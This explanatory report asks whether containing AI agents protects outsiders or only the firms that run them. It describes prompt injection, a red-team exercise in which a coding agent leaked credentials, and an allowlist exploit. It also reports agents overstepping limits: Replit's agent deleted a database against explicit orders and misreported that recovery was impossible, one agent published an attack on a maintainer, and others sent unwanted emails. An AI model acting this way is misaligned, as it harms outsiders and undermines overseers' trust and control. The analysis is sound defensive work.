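# Whether containing AI agents protects outsiders and society, or only the firms that run them

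## Agent containment and the claim that it protects only the firm using it

Agent containment means limiting what an AI agent can reach or change, whatever the agent tries to do. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, say this ability to act is the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI, because agents directly affect the systems they connect to and leave people fewer chances to step in.

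According to one argument, only the firms that pay for containing AI agents benefit from it. On this view, the usual measures protect a firm's own data and machines but leave harm to others uncompensated and do nothing about the gravest risks of advanced AI. The argument draws on engineering, economics and a theory of where catastrophes would come from.

### A retailer and its agent

A hypothetical retailer with a few hundred employees and an online shop licenses a model from an AI company and gives the resulting agent access to its files, its customer database, an email account and the web. The agent answers complaints, reorders stock, checks competitors' prices and drafts the weekly sales report. It does much of this at night, when nobody is watching.

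*How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, sorts the dangers by where they start. An employee might tell the agent to skip a check he finds annoying. The agent might take a harmful step that nobody asked for, because it misread the situation or found an unexpected path to its goal. Or an attacker might plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection).

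The retailer could have a person approve every action. Anthropic tried this with its coding agent and found that users approved roughly 93% of the requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew. Containment instead lets the agent work unsupervised but restricts what it can do.

A sandbox is a computing environment in which the agent's code can reach only the files and networks the firm has opened to it. The retailer's agent compiles the sales report in a sandbox, with access only to a copy of last week's orders. If the code goes wrong, the retailer's payroll server keeps running.

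Egress control limits what can leave the sandbox, usually through a list of permitted network destinations. The retailer lists its suppliers' ordering sites, its courier's site and a few websites that publish competitors' prices, and requests to any other address fail.

Permission limits restrict which tools, accounts and actions the agent may use. The retailer lets its agent read customer records but not alter them, and issue refunds only up to $50. Security engineers call this least privilege, which Bengio and colleagues define as keeping an agent's capabilities to the minimum necessary for its current task and adjusting them as the task changes. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave their agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access-control frameworks consistently.

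Rollback means restoring a system to a saved earlier state after an agent has damaged it. For example, a retailer might save a copy of its stock ledger every hour. If an agent garbles ten thousand entries at three o'clock, staff restore the copy from two o'clock and lose an hour's changes.

Engineers use "blast radius" to mean the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic splits the risk of running an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the size of the damage. It reports that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the potential damage grows with capability and access. Containment limits the potential damage, but it also makes the agent less useful. An agent that sees only last week's orders can do little harm, but it can't answer complaints. The retailer connected the email account and the web because the valuable work requires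 them.

### Developers, deployers and everyone else

The company that trained the model is the developer, and the retailer, which runs the agent for its own purposes, is the deployer. A cloud company may rent out the isolated machines. Bengio and colleagues divide the work of least privilege among all three. Developers build permission checks into the agent, deployers set its scope and decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud platforms supply environments with restricted files and networks.

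An outsider, or third party, is a person or organisation that neither runs the agent nor has a contract covering its actions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a case much like the retailer's, in which a misconfigured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for its other users. The service's operator can see the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it. The operator and its users are outsiders. The retailer did not intend to harm them and may never learn that it did.

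Besides particular outsiders, there is society at large, the public that depends on shared systems such as payments, power and hospitals. Most of these people will never have heard of the retailer or the model's developer.

The retailer's customers are a borderline case of outsiders. They have a contract with the retailer, can shop elsewhere, and may have a legal claim if it loses their data. But the contract covers the sale and delivery of shoes. No customer chose to let an agent read the database, and none can change what the agent may send or to whom. If the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, the customers lose privacy and the retailer loses some business. Whether the customers count as outsiders depends on how far their contract covers what the agent does.

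The distinction between developer and deployer is also unclear, because AI companies run agents on their own work. A developer that tests its model on realistic tasks, or uses it to write code for the next model, is a deployer in the same sense as the retailer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes tens of thousands of agents working inside these companies at any given time, and cites an OpenAI figure of 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day. These agents are also the most capable in existence, since developers use new systems internally before anyone else gets them. Anthropic says its engineers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused to do a year earlier.

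This report therefore distinguishes deployer's containment, which a business such as the retailer places around agents used in its own work, from developer's containment, which an AI company places around models it is training, testing or using internally. The two share many techniques but address different risks. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between testing, where the concern is that the agent may escape its bounds, and deployment, where the agent acts on a connected network and might persuade or exploit other agents there.

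### External cost and catastrophic risk

An external cost is harm that one party's decision causes to someone else and that the party does not pay for. If the retailer's agent slows down a price site and the retailer fully compensates the site and its users, they were still harmed, but the cost is no longer external.

Agents can multiply such costs quickly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares an agent with a clerk. A clerk who misreads one page makes one bad order, while an agent keeps ordering until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent. Suppose the retailer's agent places forty mistaken orders for winter coats overnight, and the staff cancel them in the morning. Cancelling the orders corrects the retailer's stock ledger, but the haulier whom the supplier had booked to carry the coats still loses a day's work and has no contract with the retailer. Economists'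 two standard remedies for this are liability, which makes the party that caused the harm pay afterwards, and regulation, which constrains the action beforehand.

Choi gives a simple formula for external cost when an attacker compromises a firm's AI. If *p* is the probability of a breach and *L* is the loss the firm itself would suffer, the firm's expected loss is *p* × *L*. A breach may also harm customers, business partners or infrastructure, and the firm may not bear that loss. If *e* is this outside harm as a proportion of the firm's own loss, society's expected loss is (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*. Suppose, using invented figures, that the retailer has a 2% chance this year of a breach that would cost it $1 million and cost others $500,000, so *e* is 0.5. The retailer's expected loss is $20,000 and society's is $30,000. A retailer that counts only its own losses would pay up to $20,000 to remove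 the risk, although removing it is worth $30,000 to society.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths, economic collapse or lasting loss of human control. Forty orders for coats or a stolen customer list fall far short of that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the emerging risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control among the malfunctions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* grades loss of control from mere deviations through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. It counts the incidents of 2026 as the first real-world series of bounded loss of control, and traces all of them to AI companies' internal use of their own systems.

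Discussions of catastrophe usually centre on frontier training, the training of the most capable models of the time. This includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and training strengthens behaviour that earns reward. A catastrophe that began there would also be an extreme external cost, because the developer could lose everything it owns and still pay for only a small fraction of the damage.

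### The argument in five steps

With these terms, the argument runs as follows.

(1) Containment limits damage to the systems and data of the firm that runs the agent.

(2) An agent can harm outsiders while containment works as designed.

(3) The firm pays little of that harm, so it does not buy containment to prevent it.

(4) Catastrophic risks come from training and using frontier models, which containment does not reach.

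(5) Therefore money spent on containment does not reduce catastrophic risk.

The argument has no canonical text. Its parts come from different literatures, whose authors were often after something else.

Premise (1) reflects how vendors describe their products. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated environments, says the several layers of isolation in its agent sandboxes "protect your host system", meaning the customer's own machine. Security research can be used to support premise (2). The formal definition of an AI sandbox in *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) includes a term for residual risk, which covers whatever crosses the boundary outward despite the controls. The price-monitoring agent is a more everyday case. If the retailer has put the price site on its list of permitted destinations, egress control lets every query through, as intended.

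Premise (3) applies the economics of external costs to security budgets. Choi's formula gives the reasoning for a firm that runs AI, and Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, makes a companion argument about the companies that supply it. Tsoy models one provider of a language model that sells to several competing firms, and finds that the provider may invest too little in safety because it is not fully paid for the benefit its investment creates. In the same model, competition generally pushes the firms that buy the model to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

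Premise (4) rests partly on the idea that containment and alignment are different kinds of work. Alignment means making a model intend what its developers and users want, whereas containment limits what it can do. Someone who expects catastrophe to come from the intentions of very capable models will favour alignment, or restraint in training such models, and will consider a sandbox irrelevant. The premise also draws on the charge that companies neglect the largest risks in particular. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes competing AI firms' approach to catastrophic risk as "we'll deal with it when we get there", calls this a market failure, and proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy.

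The conclusion in (5) has a longer history in debates about which safety work markets will pay for and which needs outside money. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out that safety research is partly a public good, so developers have trouble coordinating to supply it. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for gaps in this research by sorting 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They then asked whether reputation, regulation or a more useful product gave the companies a reason to do each kind of research. Work on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful, accounted for 39% of the papers. None fell into the category closest to containment, which covers techniques for making a model less dangerous even if it is misaligned. Yet Delaney and colleagues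 did not include this category among the three neglected fields where they expected company incentives to stay weak.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post written afterward on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such incidents have given AI companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security, so donors add little by funding work that the companies would soon do anyway. The post recommends policy advocacy and research on verifying treaties, and counts ambitious alignment projects among the work that companies' incentives do not already cover. It also argues that good control measures inside the companies become very important once AI systems are capable of taking over.

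The forum post supports a conclusion like (5) with a different argument, about whose money makes a difference. That argument would apply to a donor's grant even if containment worked perfectly against catastrophe. In the five-step argument, (5) rests almost entirely on (4). If containment cannot address catastrophic risk, then spending on it cannot reduce that risk, whoever pays. Premises (1) to (3) support a separate conclusion, that outsiders get less protection than they would if firms paid for the harm.

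The word "containment" may also change its meaning between premises (1) and (4). This is easy to do because related terms already have several meanings. Singh and colleagues observe that in systems security a sandbox restricts a program's permissions and resources, while AI researchers also use the word for simulators and supervised trials. In (1), containment most naturally means deployer's containment, the measures the retailer buys. If it means the same in (4), then (4) means that the retailer's sandbox has no bearing on how an AI company trains its next model, and (5) covers only what businesses like the retailer spend. If (4) is about developer's containment, it means that barriers around a frontier model do nothing about catastrophe, even while the developer is training that model or using it internally. That is a much larger claim, which can't be settled with evidence about retailers.

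## What sandboxes, permission limits and rollback protect

Docker promises to protect its customer's own machine, which fits premise (1), that containment limits damage to the systems and data of the firm that runs the agent. Docker also focuses on the customer when it describes the remaining dangers, warning that the agent's actions "can still affect you". Deno rents out sandboxes for AI-generated code, and its *Security* documentation gives the aim as keeping "organization data and infrastructure safe". Neither company says it protects the people at the other end of the agent's connections.

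A sandbox may do more than its product documentation describes, because the documentation covers what customers pay for. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains sandboxing as confining a program to explicitly allowed resources, "protecting everything else". In principle, that includes the rest of the world, but whether outsiders benefit depends on the mechanism.

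### Files and credentials

File isolation determines which parts of a disk the agent's code can access. The operating system can enforce this through rules on a single program. Alternatively, the agent can run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk, and the owner chooses which folders to attach. Docker uses virtual machines and offers two ways to attach a project. In direct mode the agent edits the programmer's actual files, while in clone mode it works on a private copy and can only read the originals. Deno starts each virtual machine from a clean disk and wipes the disk at the end, unless the customer has attached lasting storage.

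Keeping the retailer's payroll files out of the agent's reach protects the retailer from a loss. Customers also benefit if the hidden files include their addresses and purchases, because an agent that can't read the customer database can't leak it. They get this protection because the retailer has its own reasons to hide the files that contain their data.

An agent may need passwords or keys to act on a firm's accounts, and it can leak any that it holds. Deno and Docker therefore let the agent use keys without holding them. Deno gives the agent's code a placeholder and substitutes the real key only when a request leaves the sandbox for an approved destination. Docker sends the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program outside the virtual machine that adds the key on the way out.

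Anthropic has evidence that the model can't be trusted to protect credentials. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, one of its researchers tricked a colleague into giving the company's coding agent, Claude Code, a harmful prompt. Over 25 repetitions, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an external address 24 times. Nobody suffered a loss because the researcher was monitoring the exercise. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the agent's environment could have stopped it, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing request.

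Hiding a key prevents theft, but the agent can still use the key through the proxy. Docker's sandboxes, for example, can forward requests for digital signatures to the programmer's own machine. The private keys never leave that machine, but programs inside the sandbox can still obtain signatures. Similarly, the retailer's agent can send email without seeing the mail password, so hiding the password doesn't protect customers from false messages sent by the agent. It still helps outsiders indirectly, because a thief who stole the password could write to customers in the retailer's name until somebody changed the password.

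### Permitted destinations

Egress control also usually works through a proxy. The proxy is the sandbox's only route to the network, and it checks each requested destination against a list. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox for Claude Code, argues that file isolation and network isolation depend on each other. An agent with free network access could send out any sensitive file it can read, and an agent with free file access could get out of the sandbox and onto the network. Network isolation is meant to prevent leaks of sensitive information and malware downloads, both of which would harm the user first.

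Anthropic later learned that a list of permitted destinations can allow more than its author intends. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, must contact Anthropic's servers to function, so their address is on the list. But the same address also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic customer's account. Someone outside the company reported that an attacker could use this to have files from a user's work folder sent to the attacker's account. The proxy had let the files through because their destination was on the list.

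Anthropic now recommends treating each entry on such a list as "a capability grant", because an agent allowed to contact an address can use every function reachable there. A service at one address may store files, send messages, take orders and run programs, and a list that names only the address can't allow one of these functions without allowing the rest. Docker gives a similar warning about its default list, where one broad entry for Google covers many services unrelated to AI.

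Finer control is possible. Anthropic repaired Cowork by adding a second proxy that reads traffic to Anthropic's servers and rejects any request that doesn't belong to the user's own session. Anthropic could write that rule because it runs the service and knows what a legitimate request looks like. The retailer knows much less about its courier's website. It permits the site so that the agent can track parcels, but if the site also accepts bookings, the agent can order unneeded vans. To prevent this, the retailer would need a rule that allows tracking but blocks booking, and would have to revise it whenever the courier changed its site.

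Pirch and colleagues recommend filters that operate at this level, such as limits on which accounts an agent may contact through a messaging service. Current products fall far short of this. Of the four popular open-source agents they examined, only Nvidia's NemoClaw fully implemented even ordinary network filtering, while one other had a partial version and two had none.

### Permissions and human approval

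Permission limits restrict what an agent can do. In Docker's example, a programmer who wants an agent to investigate a fault in a cloud billing service creates a credential that can only read data, and only from that service. If the agent decides to fix the fault by deleting everything and starting again, the cloud provider refuses the request, whatever the agent's reasoning. Claude Cowork applies a comparable limit to folders, which a user can open for reading only, for reading and writing, or for reading and writing without deletion.

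Whom a limit protects depends on the action it forbids. A ban on altering or deleting records protects the retailer's records. The $50 cap on refunds protects the retailer's money, since customers are unlikely to object to receiving too much. A cap on emails or price queries per hour would protect other people, and the same mechanisms could enforce it. Pirch and colleagues give a few examples of limits on actions that reach outside the system, such as barring a summarising tool from sending network requests without explicit authorisation, but their concern there is still the user's private data. They also found that agents rarely offer fine-grained permissions of any kind.

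Human approval is the most general mechanism because a reviewer could reject a proposed action to protect anyone it might hurt. But the reviewer works for the firm, knows little about the outsiders affected, and may approve almost every request, as Anthropic's users did. Anthropic has since given many of these decisions to a classifier, a model that judges each proposed command. It blocks about 83% of actions in which the agent oversteps its task and about 0.4% of harmless commands.

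Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. This way of supervising suits a programmer whose files have backups, but it protects people outside the firm less, because an interruption can't recall a message that has already arrived.

### Three designs at one company

Anthropic's engineering account of May 2026 describes how it combined these mechanisms in three products.

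The first is claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which can also write and run code. The code runs in a container, an isolated compartment on Anthropic's servers whose files disappear when the session ends. Anthropic says this design protects "our own infrastructure and each tenant from one another", where a tenant is a customer sharing the servers. The user's computer needs no protection because none of the code runs on it.

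Premise (1) is too narrow for this design. Suppose one customer's session produces code that tries to read another customer's files. The container protects the second customer, as Anthropic intended, even though she did not run the agent and has no contract with the person who did. But she has a contract with Anthropic, which would soon lose business if its customers could read each other's files. Containment on shared servers therefore protects the company that hosts the agent and all its customers, including the one who runs the agent.

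The second product, Claude Code, works on a programmer's own machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before writing, running commands or using the network. When users stopped paying attention to the requests, Anthropic added a sandbox that lets the agent write inside the project folder without asking and keeps network access off by default. Requests for approval fell by 84% in the company's internal use, but that figure doesn't measure how much damage the sandbox prevented, to users or to anyone else.

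Claude Cowork, the third, is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge technical commands. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access to a folder the user selects. Credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Anthropic accepts that a compromised agent could damage the folder, but designed the machine so that the agent can reach nothing else until the user adds connectors, which link it to other services. Once the user connects an email account, the virtual machine no longer limits whom the agent can affect.

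Isolation also makes complaints harder to investigate. A company's security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. If an outsider reports strange traffic, administrators can't watch it live with their usual tools and must reconstruct what happened from event logs they retrieve afterwards.

Anthropic sorts risks into three types by cause rather than by victim (misuse by users, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside), and all three can harm outsiders. The clearest case is a user who directs the agent to harm somebody else. On a programmer's machine, that user also decides which folders and network destinations the agent can access, so the sandbox does little to stop them. A misbehaving model can harm whoever owns the systems it can reach, and the nearest of these belong to the user. Attackers mostly want the user's data, but that data may describe other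 people, and a hijacked agent can write to strangers in the user's name.

Anthropic describes four risks that it missed, and they show that its attention was on its users and customers. Three exposed users' machines, credentials or files, and the fourth was that corporate security teams could not see inside the virtual machine. An engineering team naturally hears first from its own users and customers, while a stranger who received unwanted traffic from an agent would often not know whom to contact.

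### What rollback can restore

The mechanisms described so far restrict an action beforehand, whereas rollback repairs its effects afterwards. *Revisable by Design* (2026) is a theoretical paper on agents that change course during a task. It treats the agent's context (its instructions and accumulated information) as always reversible, because the system can cut it back to an earlier point. It treats changes to the world as only partly reversible, depending on the action.

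*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that save and restore the state of agents. Some save only the agent's conversation and progress. Others save the project's files, and the most thorough save a whole virtual machine, including its memory and running programs. None of them covers what the researchers call the outside world, which includes remote services, payment systems and mailboxes. Rolling back an agent therefore does not undo the changes it has made there.

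*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party doing the repair must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A firm can prepare for the first two requirements. The retailer, for instance, keeps hourly copies of the stock ledger and controls the server that stores it. But a firm can't control the third requirement once information has left the firm, as happened when a haulier lost a day's work because of the mistaken coat orders.

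Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how many of the actions available to agents are recoverable. They sorted 536 tools into five classes, from those that essentially only read to those with the least recoverable effects. They put 333 in the lowest class and 115 of the other 203 (57%) in the highest, which includes any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders, even if the sender can later delete the message. These labels are provisional. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels and 67 were higher. The counts also show which tools exist, not how often agents use them. Still, they suggest that a large share of the tools that change anything have effects that restoring a backup can't undo.

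*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that the ability to reverse external effects such as payments was even rarer. *Parallax* (2026) proposes an agent design that saves a copy before every destructive action. The paper acknowledges that these copies limit damage only within the local environment, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect external systems.

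Restoring an earlier state can also cause new losses. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring an old copy of a file erased legitimate changes that someone had made after the agent's edit. Wu and colleagues showed on LangGraph, a framework for building agents, that a rollback could cause a duplicate payment, because it returned the agent to a point before the payment although the money had already been sent. They also describe a programming agent that removes malicious code from a project and scans the result. If a rollback restores the infected files but keeps the record of the clean scan, the agent may publish the infected version as safe. A rollback meant to protect the firm would then endanger whoever installs its software.

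### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, an agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, Jason Lemkin's community for software businesses. Lemkin was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes software from ordinary instructions. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing and had repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters. But the warnings were only text, and the agent still had full access because Replit then used one database for both experiments and live data. SaaStr says it had not realised this.

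The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. In posts of 18 July that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin repeated the claim, then corrected himself, writing that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, so accounts differ on the method, but in both the data came back. The Stack noted that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes.

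Lemkin discovered the deletion himself and suffered most of the loss. heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a news report on the incident, says that the application was a demonstration but the data was real, and that he estimated he lost about 100 hours of work. SaaStr reports no harm to the outsiders, who were the executives and companies whose entries temporarily disappeared from someone else's database.

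The case meets all three of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements. A usable copy existed, Lemkin could restore it, and nobody outside seems to have acted on the empty database. But if the agent had emailed the 1,206 records to a stranger, restoring the database would not have helped the executives, because the stranger would still have had the records.

Even for a firm's own data, rollback can restore only what the saved history covers. Replit now says its checkpoints capture a project's code, files, conversation with the agent and connected databases. Neon, which supplies the database technology, says Replit can return a database to any moment within a retention window. Damage that nobody notices until the window has passed can no longer be rolled back. Restoring a live backup also replaces the current data, and Replit warns that customers need its support staff to recover the replaced data.

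Replit's main repair was a permission limit. Its projects now have separate databases for development and live use, and Replit says the agent cannot modify the live one. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one, but only when the customer publishes the application. The limit blocks the kind of change that the eleven warnings failed to prevent, and like the rollback, it protects the customer building the application.

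The Replit incident is good evidence for premise (1) because the agent's damage stayed inside one customer's project and the remedies addressed that customer's loss. SaaStr noted that the incident could have been far worse if database access had leaked between customers.

### A barrier works in both directions

A serious objection to premise (1) is that a blocked connection protects the people at both ends of it. If the retailer has left the price site off its list of allowed sites, the misconfigured price-monitoring agent's flood of queries never leaves the sandbox. This protects the site's operator and users, even though nobody at the retailer considered them. Docker's sandboxes refuse every destination that the network policy doesn't allow, and Claude Code's sandbox starts with the network closed. An agent with no network access and no connectors can hardly harm an outsider unless a person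 later carries its work out of the sandbox.

Containment therefore does more than limit the firm's own losses. The five-step argument can still hold only if premise (1) is about purpose, meaning that firms choose containment to protect themselves and any benefit to outsiders is a side effect. The documentation from Docker and Deno supports that version of the premise.

Some sandboxes are also meant to protect the outside world. Singh and colleagues, who study sandboxes as places for testing AI, include outward harm in their threat model, the list of dangers a design must address. In one of their examples, a warehouse robot is tested inside a guarded work area on a separated network, and a safety relay trips if the robot presses too hard. They also discuss cyber ranges, closed networks in which researchers can stage and replay attacks. An AI company that tests its model's hacking skills has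 the same reason to close the network. Premise (1) therefore describes a deployer's containment better than a developer's, whose whole purpose can be to keep a dangerous system away from other people.

For a business such as the retailer, the list of allowed destinations protects outsiders by accident and unevenly, because the retailer writes it to suit the work it wants done. A hospital on another continent is very well protected, since it isn't on the list and the agent can't connect to it. The suppliers, the courier and the price sites get very little protection because the retailer has opened a connection to each of them. The agent also contacts them every night, so a mistake is most likely to reach them.

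A price site already on the list needs a different kind of filter, a cap on the number of queries. The retailer might well accept a limit of a few hundred an hour if asked, since it only wants shoe prices. But excessive queries cause the retailer no obvious loss, so its engineers have little reason to think of a cap themselves.

Outsiders also cannot count on the protection they have. The retailer can add a destination to the agent's allowed list at any time without telling anyone who would be affected, and good containment may encourage the retailer to give the agent more access. The price site's operator has no say in the list and usually no way of knowing it exists.

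What outsiders gain from each mechanism depends on whether it happens to deny the agent an action that would have reached them:

| Mechanism | Loss it limits | Whose loss | Do outsiders gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File isolation | Damage to files outside the work folder, or their disclosure | The deployer's | By accident, if the hidden files contain their data |
| Isolation between customers on shared servers | One customer's agent reading or damaging another's data | The hosting company's and its customers' | By design for the host's other customers; not at all for anyone else |
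| Credentials kept outside the sandbox | Theft and later abuse of passwords and keys | The deployer's | By accident, since a thief can't use the keys against them |
| Egress control | Leaked data and downloaded malicious software | The deployer's | By accident at unlisted destinations; not at all from permitted traffic to listed ones |
| Read-only and scoped permissions | Unwanted changes, deletions and spending | The deployer's | By accident in most cases; by design if the firm limits messages, orders or queries for their sake |
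| Human approval | Harmful actions that the reviewer notices | Mainly the deployer's | By accident; by design if the firm requires review of actions that affect them |
| Snapshots and rollback | Loss of saved data and working time | The deployer's | Not at all once they have received the information or acted on it |

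## How outsiders are harmed while containment holds

Premise (2) concerns harm through permitted actions, where every barrier around the agent works and the agent uses only the access its deployer gave it, but someone outside the firm still gets hurt. Suppose a customer complains that her boots leak, and the retailer's agent replies with another customer's order history attached, which shows her where that customer lives. The agent has to read customer records and send email to answer complaints, so no barrier stops the message.

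An action is "permitted" here if the agent's access allows it, even if its instructions forbid it. The retailer may have told the agent to keep customers' details private, but the agent could still act against that instruction, as Replit's agent acted against Lemkin's warnings.

A failed barrier is a different problem, because it lets the agent reach something the firm meant to block, and engineers can look for the fault and repair it. A barrier can also be missing because the firm left open access that the agent's work never required. Replit could separate its databases without making its agent much less useful, but the retailer's agent can't do its job without email.

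The line between a missing barrier and a permitted action is blurry, because after almost any accident somebody can think of a limit that would have prevented it and argue that containment was incomplete. It is reasonable to count an action as permitted if the deployer, knowing the risk, would still grant the access because the work depends on it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* proposes widening the definition of a breach to include harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or discriminatory decisions, as well as security violations. A firm that monitors only for violations of its access rules would find none in the case of the leaking boots.

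### Six actions by the retailer's agent

Suppose the retailer expands the agent's job. The agent may now reply to public reviews, adjust the shop's prices and update a free shoe-sizing program that other online shops install. It could then do any of the following without crossing a barrier:

| Action | Permission that allows it | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file in its work folder | Writing to the folder | Yes, from a backup | The retailer |
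| Sending one customer's record to another | Reading records and sending email | No | The customer whose record it is |
| Falsely accusing a customer of fraud | Replying to public reviews | In part: people who read the reply before its deletion may still believe it | The customer |
| Placing a fraudulent order | Ordering from listed suppliers | In part: cancelling doesn't restore lost work or sales | The supplier and its other customers |
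| Publishing a faulty software package | Releasing updates | In part: installed copies remain | Other shops and their customers |
| Setting prices in step with rivals' agents | Reading rivals' prices and changing its own | In part: prices can fall, but past buyers have already overpaid | Shoppers, while the retailer gains |

A leak can come from steps that are each harmless on their own. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to start a new project by copying a settings file from an older one, and then to publish the project. The file contains a private key, so publishing the project exposes the key. The researchers observed that this could happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

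A fraudulent order may also look normal. A retailer's agent might order 500 pairs of boots to get a bulk discount, planning to cancel 450 of them once the supplier has confirmed the price. Meanwhile, the supplier may have turned away another shop, which has no contract with the retailer. A mistake can be just as disruptive. *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of likely disputes by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the example of an agent that should buy 10 chairs at $100 each but instead buys one chair 1,000 times, turning a $1,000 purchase into a $100,000 one.

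A fault in the sizing program can reach firms the retailer has never heard of. If an update recommends shoes one size too small, the retailer can withdraw it, but shops that have already installed it keep the faulty version until someone there replaces it, and they pay for the returns.

Pricing differs from the other cases because the retailer profits from the harm. Suppose four shops sell the same boots, and each has an agent that checks the others' prices every hour. If one agent cuts its price, the others soon match it, so its shop gains few customers and earns less per pair. All four agents may end up keeping prices high without communicating. If the boots cost $66 instead of $60 and one shop sells 10,000 pairs, its customers pay $60,000 too much. These figures are invented, and Mayer Brown mentions collusion between competitors' agents only as a possibility. But containment could hold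 throughout, because each agent would only be reading public web pages and changing its own shop's prices, as its deployer wants.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions. The agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the agent also linked to the post in its response to the rejection.

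*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts by Shambaugh, reproduces what the agent's anonymous operator later disclosed. The operator ran the agent on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, inside a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, to keep the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about the work. When the agent reported a comment from a project, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

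If that account is true, the sandbox protected the operator as intended, and the attack went out through a website that the operator had told the agent to create.

Nobody has verified the account, however, and the agent may not have acted on its own. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it wrote and published the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. He found that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which he considers good evidence that the agent was operating autonomously. Whether the operator ordered the attack matters little for premise (2), because an agent under orders could have used the same accounts and website, and the sandbox would have let the post through either way.

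Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. He reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link to the agent's own post. His count was informal, and he had reason to notice hostile comments, but it suggests that some readers believed the attack. The agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

The operator knew about the complaints because the agent had passed them on. The operator said their only response was to tell it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post. Shambaugh then asked the operator to shut it down, and its account on GitHub, where it had submitted its code, became inactive.

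Shambaugh thinks he was unusually well prepared. He knew that an AI agent had written the post, so he didn't fear a violent stranger, and he had earlier removed his personal information from the databases of companies that sell it. Someone without his knowledge or free time might have left the accusation unanswered.

### Small costs that add up

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, received an unsolicited email in which an AI agent thanked him for his life's work. "I can't remember the last time I was this angry", he wrote on the social network Bluesky. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reproduced Pike's post and the email, and traced the email through the public logs of AI Village, an experiment in which the non-profit Sage gives AI agents their own computers and sets them goals. That week's goal was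 to perform random acts of kindness. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's email address in public code records, wrote to him through its Gmail account and checked that the email had been sent.

Sage had given the agents email accounts to observe how well they handled real-world tasks, so the email to Pike was a permitted action, and nobody could recall it. It harmed Pike, who had no connection with the experiment. Willison also saw people blame Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment, because the email was signed with the name of its model.

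AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the AI Village experiment's own page, reports that the agents sent hundreds of emails within days. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, expected the emails to waste very little of people's time, which may be true of each one but not necessarily of all of them together. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied only "Stop." Under the agents' goal, an act counted only if the recipient confirmed that it was appreciated. The agents concentrated on proving that their messages had been sent, and by Christmas Day they had one confirmed positive response, according to the page's AI-written summary.

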